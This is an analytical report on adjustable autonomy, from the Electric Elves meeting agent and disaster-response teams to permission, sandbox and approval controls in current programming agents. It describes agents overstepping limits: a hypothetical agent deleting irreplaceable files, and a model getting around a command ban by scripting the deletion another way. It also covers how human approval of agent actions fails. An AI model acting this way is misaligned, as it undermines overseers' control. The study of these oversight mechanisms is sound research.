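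Theorem 2 makes the corresponding claim for requiring constraints, that the agent is certain to satisfy all of them exactly when N contains all of them. Scerri and colleagues only sketch this proof and add a qualification about cycles. The agent in the last section alternated between asking and delaying, with a 50% chance of an answer each time. If the user required it to reach a state in which she had answered, it would almost certainly succeed eventually, since the chance of ten silences in a row is about one in 1,000. But no fixed number of questions guarantees an answer, so the algorithm counts the requirement as unsatisfied. A user can sensibly require Friday to ask her, but a constraint can't guarantee that she will reply.

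Both theorems apply only to the states, actions and transitions in the model. If a GPS error places the user across town when she is in her office, Friday may decide without her and break her office rule, even though it followed its policy correctly. The model could also leave out a possible event. The user's lunchtime rule limits only her own Friday, so a colleague's Friday could still move a shared meeting to noon. If the model doesn't include that possibility, the computed probability of a noon meeting will be zero, which is too low. The proofs usefully rule out errors in the calculation, but a user who hears that a rule is "guaranteed" could easily expect it to hold even when the model is wrong.

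### Ten constraints in practice

To test the effect of constraints, Scerri and colleagues merged all the users' constraints into ten distinct ones. They added these to the meeting model one at a time, in five different orders, and counted the policies that remained.

Together, the ten constraints eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states, or 43%. In the remaining states, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.289 to 2.476. Scerri and colleagues describe this as a 50% reduction in the space of strategies, but they measured that space on a logarithmic scale. The constraints roughly halved the number of digits in the number of possible policies, which means they eliminated almost all of the policies. Judging by the averages, the number of possible policies fell from a number with around 1,400 digits to one with around 600.

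The constraints also made computing the best policy faster, because value iteration had fewer states and actions to compare. Computation time fell by 28% for the original model and 53% for an enlarged version with 4,400 states. These figures include the time spent working out the consequences of the constraints. Expected utility comes last in the ranking, so the computer can work out those consequences first and then run ordinary value iteration on the remaining states and actions.

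The test probably overstates the saving for any one person, since no user was able or willing to supply ten constraints. It also measured only the number of policies and the speed of the calculation, not whether the constraints improved Friday's decisions. Even with all ten constraints, Friday usually had more than one permitted action and still had to choose among them by expected utility.

### Asimov's First Law

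Pynadath and Tambe wrote their paper in reply to *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which called on researchers to find ways of making agents safe before releasing them. Weld and Etzioni's title refers to a rule in Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Asimov's robots must obey human orders unless they conflict with this law.

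Weld and Etzioni describe a software agent that is ordered to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, a user can give the agent a *dont-disturb* constraint, in this case a rule against deleting any file that isn't also on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether the action would break the rule. If deleting a document would, the agent can copy the document to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If it finds no safe way, it must refuse the order.

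Under a weaker constraint, *restore*, the agent should clean up after itself, for example by recompressing files it had to uncompress. An order from the user overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*. Friday's algorithm has no such weaker constraint, because both forbidding and requiring constraints take priority over expected utility. A user who would like Friday to ask her before postponing a meeting, unless asking would do too much harm, has to express that through the rewards.

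The two pairs of researchers also used constraints for different reasons. Weld and Etzioni considered utility functions but worried that an agent would have to examine every plan to find the best one. They accepted a less expressive language because it fitted more easily into existing planning programs. Friday already computed utilities, so Pynadath and Tambe added constraints to provide guarantees.

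Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. They acknowledged that these assumptions needed weakening, and none of them holds in an office. Pynadath and Tambe defined constraints as probabilities of zero and one, which let them apply constraints to an agent that doesn't know whether its user will answer. But under this definition, even a tiny modelled risk can rule out a useful action, as it did with the 11:30 meeting.

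Weld and Etzioni's definition works better in one respect, because *dont-disturb* forbids only new violations. If somebody's file is already readable when the agent starts, a rule against making files readable doesn't oblige the agent to fix it. Friday's lunchtime rule covers every state with a noon meeting. If a colleague originally schedules a meeting for noon, F is true whatever Friday does. The user's other bans then have no effect on Friday's choice in that state, because F is true whether one ban is violated or several. The user could avoid this by forbidding the action of moving a meeting to noon, instead of the noon meeting.

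### Rules without a utility calculation

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues took a different approach in KAoS, a system for governing groups of software agents. People write rules, called policies, that can permit, forbid, or require an action, or waive a requirement. These differ from the policies of an MDP. The system can enforce them from outside an agent, without relying on the agent's cooperation.

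Enforcing the rules doesn't require estimates of reply times or the harm caused by waiting, so it suits agents that different people have built in different ways. But someone still has to choose among the permitted actions. Rules alone also don't let Friday look ahead as its model did. A program that checked one action at a time would allow the postponement at 11:30, since no rule directly forbids it, and would then leave Friday with no permitted action at 11:45. The people writing the rules would have to foresee that combination.

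Permission settings in current language-model agents are more like KAoS than Friday. In these agents, a language model chooses actions such as editing a file or running a command, and a separate program carries them out. Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic released in 2025, lets users specify which actions to allow, ask about or deny. A deny rule overrides an allow rule for the same action, much as Friday ranks bans first. Codex, a programming agent from OpenAI, can run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that can prevent them from changing files outside a project's folder.

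Users can also write limits as ordinary instructions, such as "never delete a file without asking me", which the model reads before it starts work. An instruction like this may influence the model, but it doesn't block anything by itself.

| Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Deny rule | The program that carries out the model's actions |
| Ask rule | The same program, together with the person who reviews the request |
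| Sandbox | The operating system |
| Written instruction | The model's own compliance |

An ask rule makes the agent question the user before it acts, but its value depends on how carefully the user reads the question. A deny rule is firmer, though it covers only the actions it describes. If a user forbids a particular command for deleting files, the model might write a short script that deletes them another way, perhaps without intending to evade the rule. Friday had only a handful of actions, so its designers could list them all and check each one against the user's constraints. Nobody can make such a list for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, so it is safer to restrict which files those programs can change than to forbid particular commands.

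## What the deployment and the experiments showed

Ten members of the research group used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. Five to ten Fridays usually ran at once, along with two agents that matched people by ability and interest. Visitors sometimes got temporary Fridays. Scerri and colleagues write that several people began using the system daily only after MDPs replaced the decision trees. They don't date the change, but the figures for these seven months seem to describe mainly the new method.

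### Meetings and auctions

Friday monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings did not go ahead as scheduled, including regular meetings that somebody cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own, and the users made the rest. If those shares held for everyone, Friday changed about a quarter or more of the meetings without a decision from its user.

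Some users had fewer than 20 monitored meetings and others had more than 250. If the total of 700 is the sum of the users' separate counts, two users with more than 250 meetings each would account for over 500 of them, so the record may reflect a few busy users more than the group of ten.

Scerri and colleagues take the division of work between Fridays and users as a sign that an office needs adjustable autonomy. The counts show that both took part, but not whether each decision went to the right party, because a Friday that picked meetings to delay at random could have produced the same totals.

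The group also used auctions to choose the presenters at its research meetings. The agent closed five of the seven auctions by itself.

| Date of talk | Bids | Winning bid | Winner | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 7 | Able and willing | Scerri | Human |
| 20 July | 9 | Able and willing | Scerri | Agent |
| 27 July | 7 | Willing, not able | Kulkarni | Agent |
| 3 August | 8 | Able and willing | Nair | Agent |
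| 3 August | 4 | Able and willing | Tambe | Agent |
| 19 September | 6 | None | A visitor | Human |
| 31 October | 7 | Able and willing | Tambe | Agent |

The published version of this table gives the year as 2001. That is almost certainly a misprint, because another table in the same paper lists three of these auctions under 2000, with the same days and numbers of bids.

In six of the auctions, at least one of the nine users had not bid by the time of the decision, so the agent could evidently choose a speaker without waiting for everyone. Kulkarni was chosen even though his bid marked him as willing but not able. Scerri and colleagues see this as a sign of flexibility, but the audience might have preferred an able speaker. The agent also gave Scerri the 20 July talk when he had already given the one on 6 July. The team leader was supposed to catch such repetition, but has no chance to when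 the agent closes an auction alone.

The builders noticed that the system saved work in several ways. People sent very few emails to say a meeting would start late, and nobody had to write to colleagues to find a presenter. Users ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant wondered about marketing to computers. They also looked up their colleagues' locations on the web page instead of searching the building for them.

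These benefits are believable, but their size is unknown. The builders do not report how many such emails people sent before the deployment, and no comparable group worked without Fridays over the same months. Several users had also designed the system, so they had more reason to use it and more patience with its faults than ordinary office workers would have.

### Whether the serious errors stopped

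Scerri and colleagues consider the strongest evidence for the MDPs to be that Friday never repeated any of the four serious errors after the change. They explain that Friday now takes into account the harm a wrong cancellation would do, and that it can postpone a meeting and ask again instead of guessing. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as handing over a decision a few minutes earlier than necessary.

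The builders don't report how often the decision trees made serious errors, so it's unclear how much 700 meetings without one proves. If the trees made a serious error in one meeting out of 100, a method with the same error rate would have less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding one for 700 meetings. If the rate was one in 700 meetings, the chance would be 37%, and the clean record could easily be luck.

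Some of the errors also had few opportunities to recur. If one meeting in 50 was with somebody as senior as the division director, there would have been 14 in the seven months. A Friday that wrongly cancelled one in ten of these would still have had a 23% chance of cancelling none. The 50 successive delays, by contrast, could not recur, because a fourth rescheduling now carried an infinite penalty. Scerri and colleagues credit Friday's ability to plan one long delay instead of many short ones, but the penalty alone would have prevented a repeat.

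The builders counted no wrongly cancelled group meetings, and they are probably right because such an error is hard to miss. But someone who wants a system to succeed can easily forget a smaller error, such as a needless five-minute delay, or decide that it was reasonable. The builders acknowledge that users' feedback was too subjective to establish whether Friday's decisions were the best possible. The MDPs were probably safer than the trees, but the record does not show by how much.

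### The model's predictions and the agent's choices

The model predicted that Friday would need several strategies and that most of these would end with Friday making the decision itself. To test this, the designers calculated the value of four simple strategies in six situations and compared the results with what the MDP did. They considered only cases in which the user stays in one place, because the model doesn't account for movement. The user participates actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones.

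| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA | The MDP's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large, in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
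| Large, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Apart from the delays at the start, the MDP chose a strategy with the highest value in every row. The paper's text mentions a slight discrepancy in the first case, but the printed table doesn't contain one. The MDP never relied on H, and all its strategies ended in A, as the model predicted.

The agreement is less complete than it looks because the comparison leaves out two delays in four of the six cases. Scerri and colleagues explain that Friday used these delays to wait until it knew more about what its user would do, a sensible reason that the model doesn't include. Every strategy in the model has to begin by giving somebody control, so the model can't be used to judge whether two postponements before the first question are worth the trouble they cause. This leaves unexplained a large part of Friday's behaviour for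 colleagues who have to rearrange their mornings.

The values also give only weak support to the prediction that Friday needs several strategies. HA is the best strategy, or ties for best, in five rows, and falls short by only 0.15 in the other. An agent that always asked first and decided later would therefore lose almost nothing, provided that it chose the right moment to take back control in each situation. The order of the steps seems to matter much less than this timing, at least for the strategies in the table, whereas the failure of the fixed five-minute time-out had shown that timing matters a great deal.

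The enormous losses for H come from the exponential wait cost. The figures have no practical meaning, because no meeting could waste 10¹⁷ times what a good announcement is worth.

Because the model and the MDP both rest on the designers' assumptions about reply times and costs, their agreement mainly confirms that the MDP represents the model faithfully. It can't show whether those assumptions were right about the people in the office. The deployment logs are more independent evidence that the more complicated strategies occurred in real use, since the number of actions Friday took varied from meeting to meeting and some sequences were long.

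### Replacing an MDP with three lines of code

The model also predicts that an agent can do without an MDP when conditions barely change from one decision to the next, because the designers can work out the best strategy once and reuse it. Auctions nearly met this condition. The research meetings were all alike, so a late choice of presenter always did about the same harm. Individuals differed in how soon they bid, but those differences largely cancelled out across the team.

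The builders first used an MDP for the auctions because the method had worked for meetings. They later replaced the general MDP code with three lines that follow the HA strategy. The agent leaves the decision with the team leader until waiting longer would do more harm than good, then closes the auction. It judges the quality of its own decision by the number of bids so far, so it acts sooner when more people have bid.

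Scerri and colleagues ran both versions on the logs of three auctions. Each version produced the same result, and the closing times were similar:

| Bids | Time left when the MDP closed | Time left when the three lines closed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 8 | 29% | 23% |
| 7 | 14% | 20% |

In a four-day auction, a difference of six percentage points is about six hours. The MDP's timing varied more because it responded to each bid as it arrived, while the short version closed the auction three percentage points earlier for every extra bid. Three auctions are a small sample, and an unusual auction, such as one with a very strong early bid, might have produced a larger difference between the two versions. Still, the model was useful in practice, because the builders learned from it where they could safely remove most of their code.

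### Randomly generated teams

The researchers generated random teams to find out whether the office was a special case. Each team had between 3 and 25 people or agents able to make the decision, with random reply rates and decision qualities, and one agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than anyone else. The penalty for a delay and its length were also random. A computer then searched for the best strategy for each team.

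In 70% of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. Its length depended on how fast the wait cost grew:

- When the cost grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, which gave the decision to the best decision-maker and left it there.
- When it grew fast, most had two steps. The best decision-maker got a brief chance to answer before the instant agent took over.
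- In between, the lengths varied much more, and the strategies often included several transfers and several delays.

Even with up to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy usually had fewer than eight actions. This suggests that designers can limit the search to fairly short sequences.

The 70% figure describes the researchers' sample and can't be generalized to all teams. A sample with more slow-growing costs would have produced more single-step strategies. Every team also had an exponential wait cost, memoryless replies and constant decision quality. The experiment therefore extends the case for longer strategies to teams of many sizes, but only where the harm from waiting accelerates.

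### When the agent asks most

In another set of experiments, Scerri and colleagues changed one weight at a time in the reward function for meetings, recomputed the policy, and counted the states in which Friday would ask, delay the meeting, or announce that its user was or wasn't coming. They wanted to know whether the policy changed in sensible ways and whether a small error in a weight could do much damage.

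As the penalty for rescheduling rose, Friday delayed meetings in fewer states and announced in more states that its user would not attend, as expected. But the number of states in which it asked her what to do rose and then fell, a pattern that the researchers believed nobody had reported before.

An invented example shows why. There is a 40% chance that the user will be late, and the team loses 6 if she is late for a meeting that starts at the original time. Friday can keep the original time, delay the meeting, or ask her. Asking adds a loss of 0.8, and she always answers correctly. Friday then delays the meeting only if she is going to be late. The table gives the average loss from each choice.

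| Price of a delay | Delay | Keep the original time | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | Delay |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Ask |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Keep the original time |

Without knowing whether she will be late, Friday can make a delay as a precaution when the penalty for delaying is small, and rule one out when the penalty is very large. Her answer is valuable only when the penalty is between about 1.3 and 4 in this example, where it could change what Friday does and a wrong guess would be serious enough to justify asking.

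The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers varied the harm from keeping colleagues waiting, though partly for another reason. If waiting does little harm, Friday's own errors also do little harm, and it has no need to ask. If waiting does great harm, a slow reply would be too damaging, so Friday decides alone even when it is likely to be wrong. A designer who raised the penalty for wasting colleagues' time, hoping to make an agent check with its user more carefully, could therefore make it ask less.

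When this weight was high, Friday also postponed meetings a third time more often. A third delay normally does more harm than good, but it becomes worthwhile if the alternative is to leave a roomful of people waiting.

The policy was much less stable when the researchers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. That value affects both the worth of each action and the quality of Friday's own decisions, so the two effects can reinforce each other. The policy was stable near the settings in use but changed sharply at other settings. An office with different priorities would need to repeat the tests before it could trust rough estimates.

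Counts of states are also an imperfect guide to what users would notice. A state that occurs every morning counts the same as one that almost never occurs, so a policy under which the agent asks in twice as many states doesn't necessarily produce twice as many questions.

### The neglected robot

Scerri's group also looked for support in the research on robots mentioned at the beginning of this report. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a laptop interface through which one person directs two wheeled robots. The paper relates each robot's effectiveness to neglect, which is roughly the time since the operator last attended to it. A robot steered with a joystick can be very effective but fails almost as soon as the operator looks away, while one that wanders and maps the building on its own achieves less but is unaffected by neglect. Between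 these extremes, the operator can set points along a route or mark only regions of interest.

Scerri and colleagues modelled each of these four arrangements as a strategy. They represented joystick steering as H and full autonomy as A. They also represented setting points along a route as H, but with a wait cost that grew more slowly, since the robot can carry on for a while, and a lower decision quality, since the operator's guidance is less detailed. They represented marking regions as HDH, because a robot that can choose its own route needs her less urgently. When they plotted the value of each strategy against the chance of a response, the curves had the same general shapes as the robot curves. The curve for A was flat, and the more a strategy depended on the operator, the faster its value fell as she became less likely to respond.

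The resemblance is only in shape. The researchers had a lot of freedom in the translation, because they chose the qualities and wait costs that made each strategy represent its robot. They also call the robot curves experimental results, but Goodrich and colleagues present them as an illustration of an idea. The axes have no numbers, and the experiments were still only planned. In the first, a volunteer was to steer a robot round the top floor of a university building while repeatedly subtracting seven, starting from 3,653. The subtraction was meant to distract the volunteer, and the number of subtractions completed would indicate how much the volunteer neglected the robot.

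*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, a companion paper by Crandall and Goodrich, repeats the curves and also leaves the measurements for later. Unless Scerri's group had seen unpublished data, their model reproduced what the robot researchers expected. The exercise reasonably shows that the notation can describe robots, but it hardly tests the theory.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define neglect time as the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. They estimated it using secondary tasks, in simulation and with real robots. The estimate also gives an upper limit on how many robots one person can manage. For example, if a person can ignore each robot for three times as long as she needs to put it back on course, she can manage at most four.

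### Privacy and punctuality

Users of the Electric Elves felt that they had less privacy because Friday followed their movements and continually posted their locations on the web. Some also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch. The reward function included neither concern. Posting a location was not one of the four decisions that Friday could hand to its user, so it never took into account whether she would rather keep a particular visit private.

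Some users began to arrive a minute or two early for meetings, in case Friday decided that they were late and postponed the meeting. Their colleagues presumably benefited, but Friday could turn a two-minute delay, which people in most offices overlook, into an official announcement to everyone attending. The early arrivals also complicate the evidence on errors, because Friday had no difficult decision to make when a user arrived before it had any reason to act. Part of its clean record may therefore be due to users who had learned to work around their agents.

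The retrospective by Tambe and colleagues and the title of the AI Incident Database entry both mention social norms, the unwritten expectations people have of one another, such as how often one may reasonably postpone the same meeting. A penalty that rises with each delay captures that norm fairly well. It is harder to see how the builders could have written a penalty for making people feel watched, particularly since the same location data let Friday ask fewer questions.

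### The Travel Elves at DARPA

DARPA, which had funded the project, was pleased enough with it to ask for its own version. The office assistants needed detailed access to people's calendars, which raised problems of privacy and access to internal systems. A university group could settle these problems informally, but they were harder to settle at DARPA. The project therefore gave DARPA the Travel Elves, which could run entirely outside the agency and contact travellers on their mobile phones.

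Even this version had problems, and Knoblock and colleagues say that some of their later research grew out of them. Because a different application was chosen, DARPA also never provided the test that the office assistants most needed, which was use by people with no connection to their developers.

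## Larger teams and fallible human answers

Friday's model of a meeting assumed that its user's answers were correct and treated each decision separately. That was reasonable for one agent asking one person about her own plans. If she instead commands a group of fire engines, and each engine's agent can ask her which fire to go to, the agents compete for her time, so their decisions are no longer separate. Each agent can also see a street that she can't, so her answers may be wrong.

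In an invented example, each agent sends a question every ten minutes on average, and she needs two minutes on average to deal with one. If she takes the questions in order and both times are memoryless, the average time from question to answer with n agents is

2 / (1 − 0.2n) minutes

A single agent waits 2.5 minutes for an answer. With four agents, each waits ten minutes, and with five or more the queue keeps growing. An agent that estimated the person's response time while working alone would therefore wait too long once three others joined it, although she still answers each question as quickly as before.

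Her answers may also be wrong. If a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, her answers are worth 8 on average if she is right 90% of the time. If she is right 60% of the time, they are worth 2, the same as the agent's own decision in several earlier examples, so the team would gain nothing by waiting for her. The general model of transfer-of-control strategies can represent her errors as a lower decision quality. But every strategy ends when somebody answers, so an agent has to carry out an answer even when it has good reason to think that answer is mistaken.

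### Layered autonomy

Scerri and colleagues also proposed layered autonomy in the March 2000 paper that introduced the two decision trees. Under this scheme, a whole team can hand over a decision, as a single agent can. At the local layer, a proxy decides or asks its user, for example about volunteering for a talk. At the team layer, the proxies reach a joint decision and either commit to it or let people veto it. A fully autonomous team could settle a visitor's schedule from its members' preferences without asking anyone.

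The two layers are independent. In the earlier example of the two junior volunteers, the head of department overrules the team's choice but not either person's decision to volunteer, whether that person or their proxy made it.

Separating the layers also reduces what each person has to know. A user needs to know only about her own proxy's decision, while the team's overseer needs to see roles, plans and failures. The researchers extended a programming tool called TOPI to show the overseer this information. TOPI inferred the team's state from messages the proxies were already sending, explained the consequences of a failure, and was meant to let the overseer give a role to another agent. Each warning came with a picture of an animal, whose size indicated how serious the problem was.

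The two-week trial in March 2000 tested only the local layer, so it does not show how well people could supervise a team this way. The team layer greatly reduces the detail the overseer has to deal with, but that one person still receives problems from every part of the team.

### A decision that moves between people

A team with several people can send its questions to whoever is free. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) presents such a system for many unmanned aircraft and a few people. Asking for help is harder here than in an office because the aircraft keep flying while a decision is pending, and both the people and the aircraft are spread across different places.

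The design makes each coordination task an explicit role, rather than leaving it implicit in the aircraft's communication rules. One role might be to decide which aircraft will photograph a site. The system can then examine the role and judge whether a person could help with it. A mobile agent, a program that moves between computers, carries the decision and a transfer-of-control strategy around the group. It might visit one operator, wait two minutes, go on to a second, and decide by itself if neither answers.

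This makes the team less dependent on one busy person, but the queue remains unless the mobile agents take account of one another. If fifty of them visit the most expert operator first, she will be as overloaded as the fire commander.

### The DEFACTO experiments

In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues measured what happens when one person helps a growing team. Their system, DEFACTO, was a 2005 prototype for firefighting after a disaster, such as an airliner shot down over Los Angeles. A human incident commander worked with simulated fire engines, each controlled by a proxy developed from those in the Electric Elves. They tried to save as many buildings as possible before the fires spread.

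The researchers extended the strategy notation to teams. A_T leaves every decision with the agent team. Under A_TH, an assignment goes to the human only after the whole team has failed to find an engine for it. Under AH, each agent acts individually and passes any task it can't do immediately to the human. H gives all assignments to the human immediately.

Three volunteers tried H, AH and A_TH with four, six and ten fire engines. After two hours of practice, each volunteer did 27 runs of 15 minutes, three in each condition. The researchers compared the results with those of the team on its own, which saved 50 buildings with four engines.

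- With four engines, strategies that involved the human did better than the team alone. A_TH also saved more buildings than H for all three volunteers.
- With six engines, two of the volunteers saved fewer buildings than with four when they used AH or A_TH. The team alone improved when it got more engines.
- With ten engines, the mixed teams recovered, but for two of the volunteers the team alone beat every strategy that involved them.

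Human involvement lowered performance in some conditions, even though the volunteers were trying their best. This contradicted a 2003 study in which some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always helped. No strategy was best for every volunteer and team size. AH sometimes beat A_TH, so passing a task through the whole team before asking the human wasn't always worth the time.

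Three people and three runs per condition are very little data, and the paper reports no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Every run also started with the same fires, so a volunteer could have done better just from having seen them twenty times. The experiment is good evidence that a person can make an agent team perform worse, but not of the team size at which this usually happens.

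### Why help from one person runs out

To explain the results, Schurr and colleagues assumed that a person makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct at most B agents. The following example, with invented numbers, simplifies their model by leaving out the late start and the harm from fires still burning. Each engine completes one task a minute, worth 2 if the agents choose it and 5 if the human does. The human can direct at most four engines, and under strategy H the others stand idle.

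| Engines | Value per minute, agents decide | Value per minute, human decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 20 |

The human's advantage disappears at ten engines. In general, the agents do better alone when the number of engines times the value of their decisions exceeds B times the value of hers. Her late start and the harm from unfinished tasks would make her lose the advantage with fewer engines.

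Schurr and colleagues suggest estimating a person's decision quality from her results with the H strategy and about four agents, then using the estimate to choose a strategy for larger teams. In the example, the designers would learn from that test that her decisions are worth two and a half times as much as the agents', but not how many engines she could direct. To find that out, they would have to add engines until her results stopped improving.

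The model also doesn't explain the losses with six engines. It predicts that human help levels off as the team grows, but two volunteers saved fewer buildings in absolute terms. A person who tries to direct too many engines may make worse decisions about all of them, but the model excludes this possibility because it keeps decision quality constant. The researchers left the cause for later work.

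Another of their experiments suggests that missing information was part of the problem. They showed 20 people a flat map of two burning buildings and had them assign fire engines. When these people then saw a three-dimensional view, 90% changed their assignments. This shows that the first answers depended heavily on what people could see, though not that the new assignments were better. In the experiments on strategies, the volunteers had only the flat map, because the researchers didn't want skill at navigating the three-dimensional view to affect the scores.

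### When the team disagrees with the human

An agent team in this position shouldn't accept every human order, but it shouldn't ignore them all either, because many are better than its own decisions. In RIAACT, the continuous-time method mentioned earlier, Schurr and colleagues added a step between receiving an answer and carrying it out. Suppose the commander sends all six engines to one fire, but the agents predict that a second fire will spread. They can carry out her order or spend some of the remaining time trying to resolve the disagreement.

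The model has seven states. In two of them, either the agents or the human has control of the decision. In another four, one side has made a decision and the other either objects or does not. In the last state, the task is finished. The four actions are transferring control, deciding, resolving an objection, and executing the decision. Each takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns nothing if it misses the deadline.

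For each action in each state, the method computes a curve of expected utility against the time left. The best action at any moment is the one whose curve is highest. Each policy covers one decision by the whole team. An agent that detects a problem asks the others to commit jointly to resolving it, so the commander doesn't receive the same objection from six agents.

In one test, the human took three seconds on average to decide and the agents took half a second. The agents' decisions were worth 6 if the human agreed and 5 if she didn't, measured in buildings saved. Resolving a disagreement took nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. The computed policy was as follows:

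- If the human has control, let her decide as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain. After that, give control to the agents.
- If the agents have control, transfer it to the human until 3.9 seconds before the deadline.
- If the human objects to the agents' decision, try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

A short calculation gives a result close to the last figure. Executing the disputed decision earns 5 and executing an agreed one earns 6, so resolving the disagreement is worthwhile if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6, or 83%. With half a second allowed for executing the decision, that chance reaches 83% when about 14.4 seconds remain.

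The paper gives the value of the human's decisions as 6 if the agents agree and 7.5 if they disagree. These numbers are almost certainly swapped, because the team would lose value by resolving a disagreement if they were correct, yet the published policy resolves disagreements.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the method in DEFACTO with six agents and a simulated human. Each run began 8.7 seconds before the fires would spread out of control, with a human decision that the agents disputed. The agents' objection was useful half the time. Over 50 runs for each of five settings, the new method saved more buildings than always accepting the human's decision or always rejecting it. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve.

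In the least favourable setting, resolving took an average of 12 seconds with a standard deviation of two, and the difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.016). This is puzzling because a resolution that slow has only about a 5% chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds. The best policy should therefore be to execute the human's order at once, as the "always accept" rule does.

A simulated human was a sensible choice for a test with hundreds of runs, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is how the two sides reach agreement. The model specifies how long a resolution takes and how much an agreed decision is worth. A real commander might give in to a mistaken objection, and the agreed decision would then be worth less than her original order.

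### How people respond to current agents

Like the DEFACTO commander, users of programming agents based on language models often have many requests to judge and limited information about each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls these requests runtime approval and identifies them as the only type of safeguard it covers that pauses the agent and hands the decision to a human. Some products let the user edit an action as well as approve or reject it. Others require approval only when a command would reach outside the sandbox. An agent that pauses until its user responds follows strategy H.

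A common claim is that frequent requests wear people out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as users gradually paying less attention to what they approve. This claim about what causes users' behaviour needs stronger evidence than a record of which button they pressed.

The largest record is Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, published in early 2026. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that it covered millions of interactions. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

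Experienced users seem to keep control by watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than by answering a question before each action. This avoids the delay of strategy H, but it works only if the user notices a problem before the agent does damage. Selection may also explain part of the difference between experienced and new users, because people who disliked the agent had less reason to keep using it.

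Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, and the study, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves. Better performance could also explain the shift. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes would be expected to need fewer interventions, whether or not its users are tired.

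### Approval rates and missed dangers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure fits very different levels of attention. Users would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad and they caught all of them, or if 20% were bad and they caught only 15% of those.

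Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that they read some requests, although a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design.

Measuring attention directly requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

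Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The testers were working on a project that wasn't their own, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so ordinary users would have to be far more attentive than they were to catch most of them.

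The fall from 17% to 5% is the study's best evidence for fatigue, but there are other explanations. Testers who had seen 50 harmless requests had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Those who reached 50 may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. And fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers were already letting about 83% of the dangerous commands through early in their sessions.

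Some of those early misses may have been due to requests that people couldn't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do, so even a careful reader couldn't tell whether to approve it. The reports can't show how risky it is to turn requests off, because they leave out users who did so without an incident.

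Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said their decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They also said they adjusted their scrutiny to their trust in the agent and the time they had. These are self-reports, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that actual behaviour can fall well short of them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that an agent not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Friday's permission tree also learned from its user's answers, so it could have made the same mistake.

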